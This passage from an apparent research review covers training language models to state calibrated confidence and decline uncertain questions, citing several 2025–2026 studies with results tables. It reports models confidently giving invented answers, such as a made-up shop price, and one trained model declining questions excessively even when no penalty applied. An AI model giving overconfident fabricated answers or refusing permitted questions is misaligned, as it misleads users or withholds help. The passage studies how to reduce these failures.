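The training barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, but the error was still 0.21 on the other sets. The ranking of right answers above wrong ones also improved, but only from no better than chance to an AUC of just under 0.7. At about that AUC, a model simulated by Yona and colleagues had to withhold half its right answers to reach an error rate of 5%. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the ordinary model's answers ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better, with an AUC of 0.72, but they did worse on the other sets.

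Damani and colleagues also found that training with their reward reduced calibration error far more than prompting did. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the trained model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. The trained version that includes the analysis wrote 249 tokens per answer, compared with 92 for the ordinary model, so it would cost more to run.

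#### From mathematics to facts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same formula by averaging the reward over every threshold a user might choose. They trained Qwen3-4B only on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, its accuracy was 39.5%, against 36.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.90.

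The researchers then tested the model on SimpleQA, which it had not been trained on. For comparison, they asked several larger models from 2025 to state their confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
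| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The small model's calibration error matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but Grok 4's is a third lower, although Wu and colleagues describe all three as on par. The small model learned about confidence only from mathematics, yet it became noticeably better at judging its answers about people and places. Lower confidence overall could explain part of the improvement, because the model is wrong 94% of the time. The higher AUC suggests that it also learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones.

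By their figures, with a threshold of 50%, the untrained model would answer at least 80% of the questions wrongly, and the trained one between 40% and 46%. Training roughly halved the wrong answers, but a model that knew almost none of the facts still stated at least 50% confidence in more than 40% of its answers.

### Letting the prompt set the threshold

A fixed reward for declining can't suit every question, because it sets a single confidence threshold for answering. A threshold of 50% may be fine for a casual question about hard water but is far too low for a question about a price, and a threshold of 90% would make the assistant annoyingly cautious about everything else.

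The proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state the threshold in the prompt avoids this problem if a model can learn to follow the threshold. Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to do so by putting a different threshold in each training prompt and setting the penalty to match. But the model declined about equally often whatever the threshold was, and it declined too much even when the prompt set no penalty for errors.

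*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to one step in the training method, which divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Suppose a group has two refusals and two wrong answers. With a threshold of 50%, the scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1, and with a threshold of 90% they are 0, 0, −9 and −9. After the method subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, both groups become +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the severe penalty has the same effect on training as the mild one.

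They removed the division and reduced the largest rewards as training went on, so that the severe penalties wouldn't dominate. The smaller of their two models, Qwen3-4B, then followed the prompt. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, it declined more questions, from about 19% to 49% averaged over eight test sets, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The same change in the prompt had almost no effect under ordinary training or TruthRL's reward. When the prompt required an answer to everything, the new model was about as accurate as the ordinary one.

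This is the clearest evidence that training can change what an instruction achieves. But the model missed the 90% target by 9 points on average, and it did much worse on obscure facts. The researchers' larger model, with 30 billion parameters, missed its targets by an average of 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA. That result was no better than with ordinary training. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many subjects, the shortfall fell from 27 points to 21.

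The larger model did give fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA-Verified, but it seems to have declined more questions without getting much better at choosing which ones to answer. He et al. suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, which gives the model less basis for telling right answers from wrong ones. A shop that told this model to give a price only when it was 90% sure could expect fewer invented prices, but it couldn't expect 90% of the prices it gave to be right.

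### Customers who want an answer

Even a well-trained model may sell poorly if customers prefer an assistant that always answers. A customer who rates a reply straight away doesn't know that £24 is false, and may well prefer it to "not listed". Training on such ratings could undo the effect of rewarding the model for declining.

The training studies graded answers against known correct ones, so they don't measure whether customers dislike refusals. Wei and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning from human feedback for comparison, and it changed the average share of wrong answers by less than 5 points in either direction. This suggests that this kind of training doesn't reliably teach a model to decline, but it doesn't show that customers dislike refusals.

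According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec states that it is better to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

Customers probably mind a refusal less when it tells them how to get the answer. "The price isn't listed, but the shop can confirm it by phone" is more useful than "I don't know", but training that gives every refusal a reward of 0 doesn't favor the more useful one. A developer who wants that reply has to give it a higher reward.
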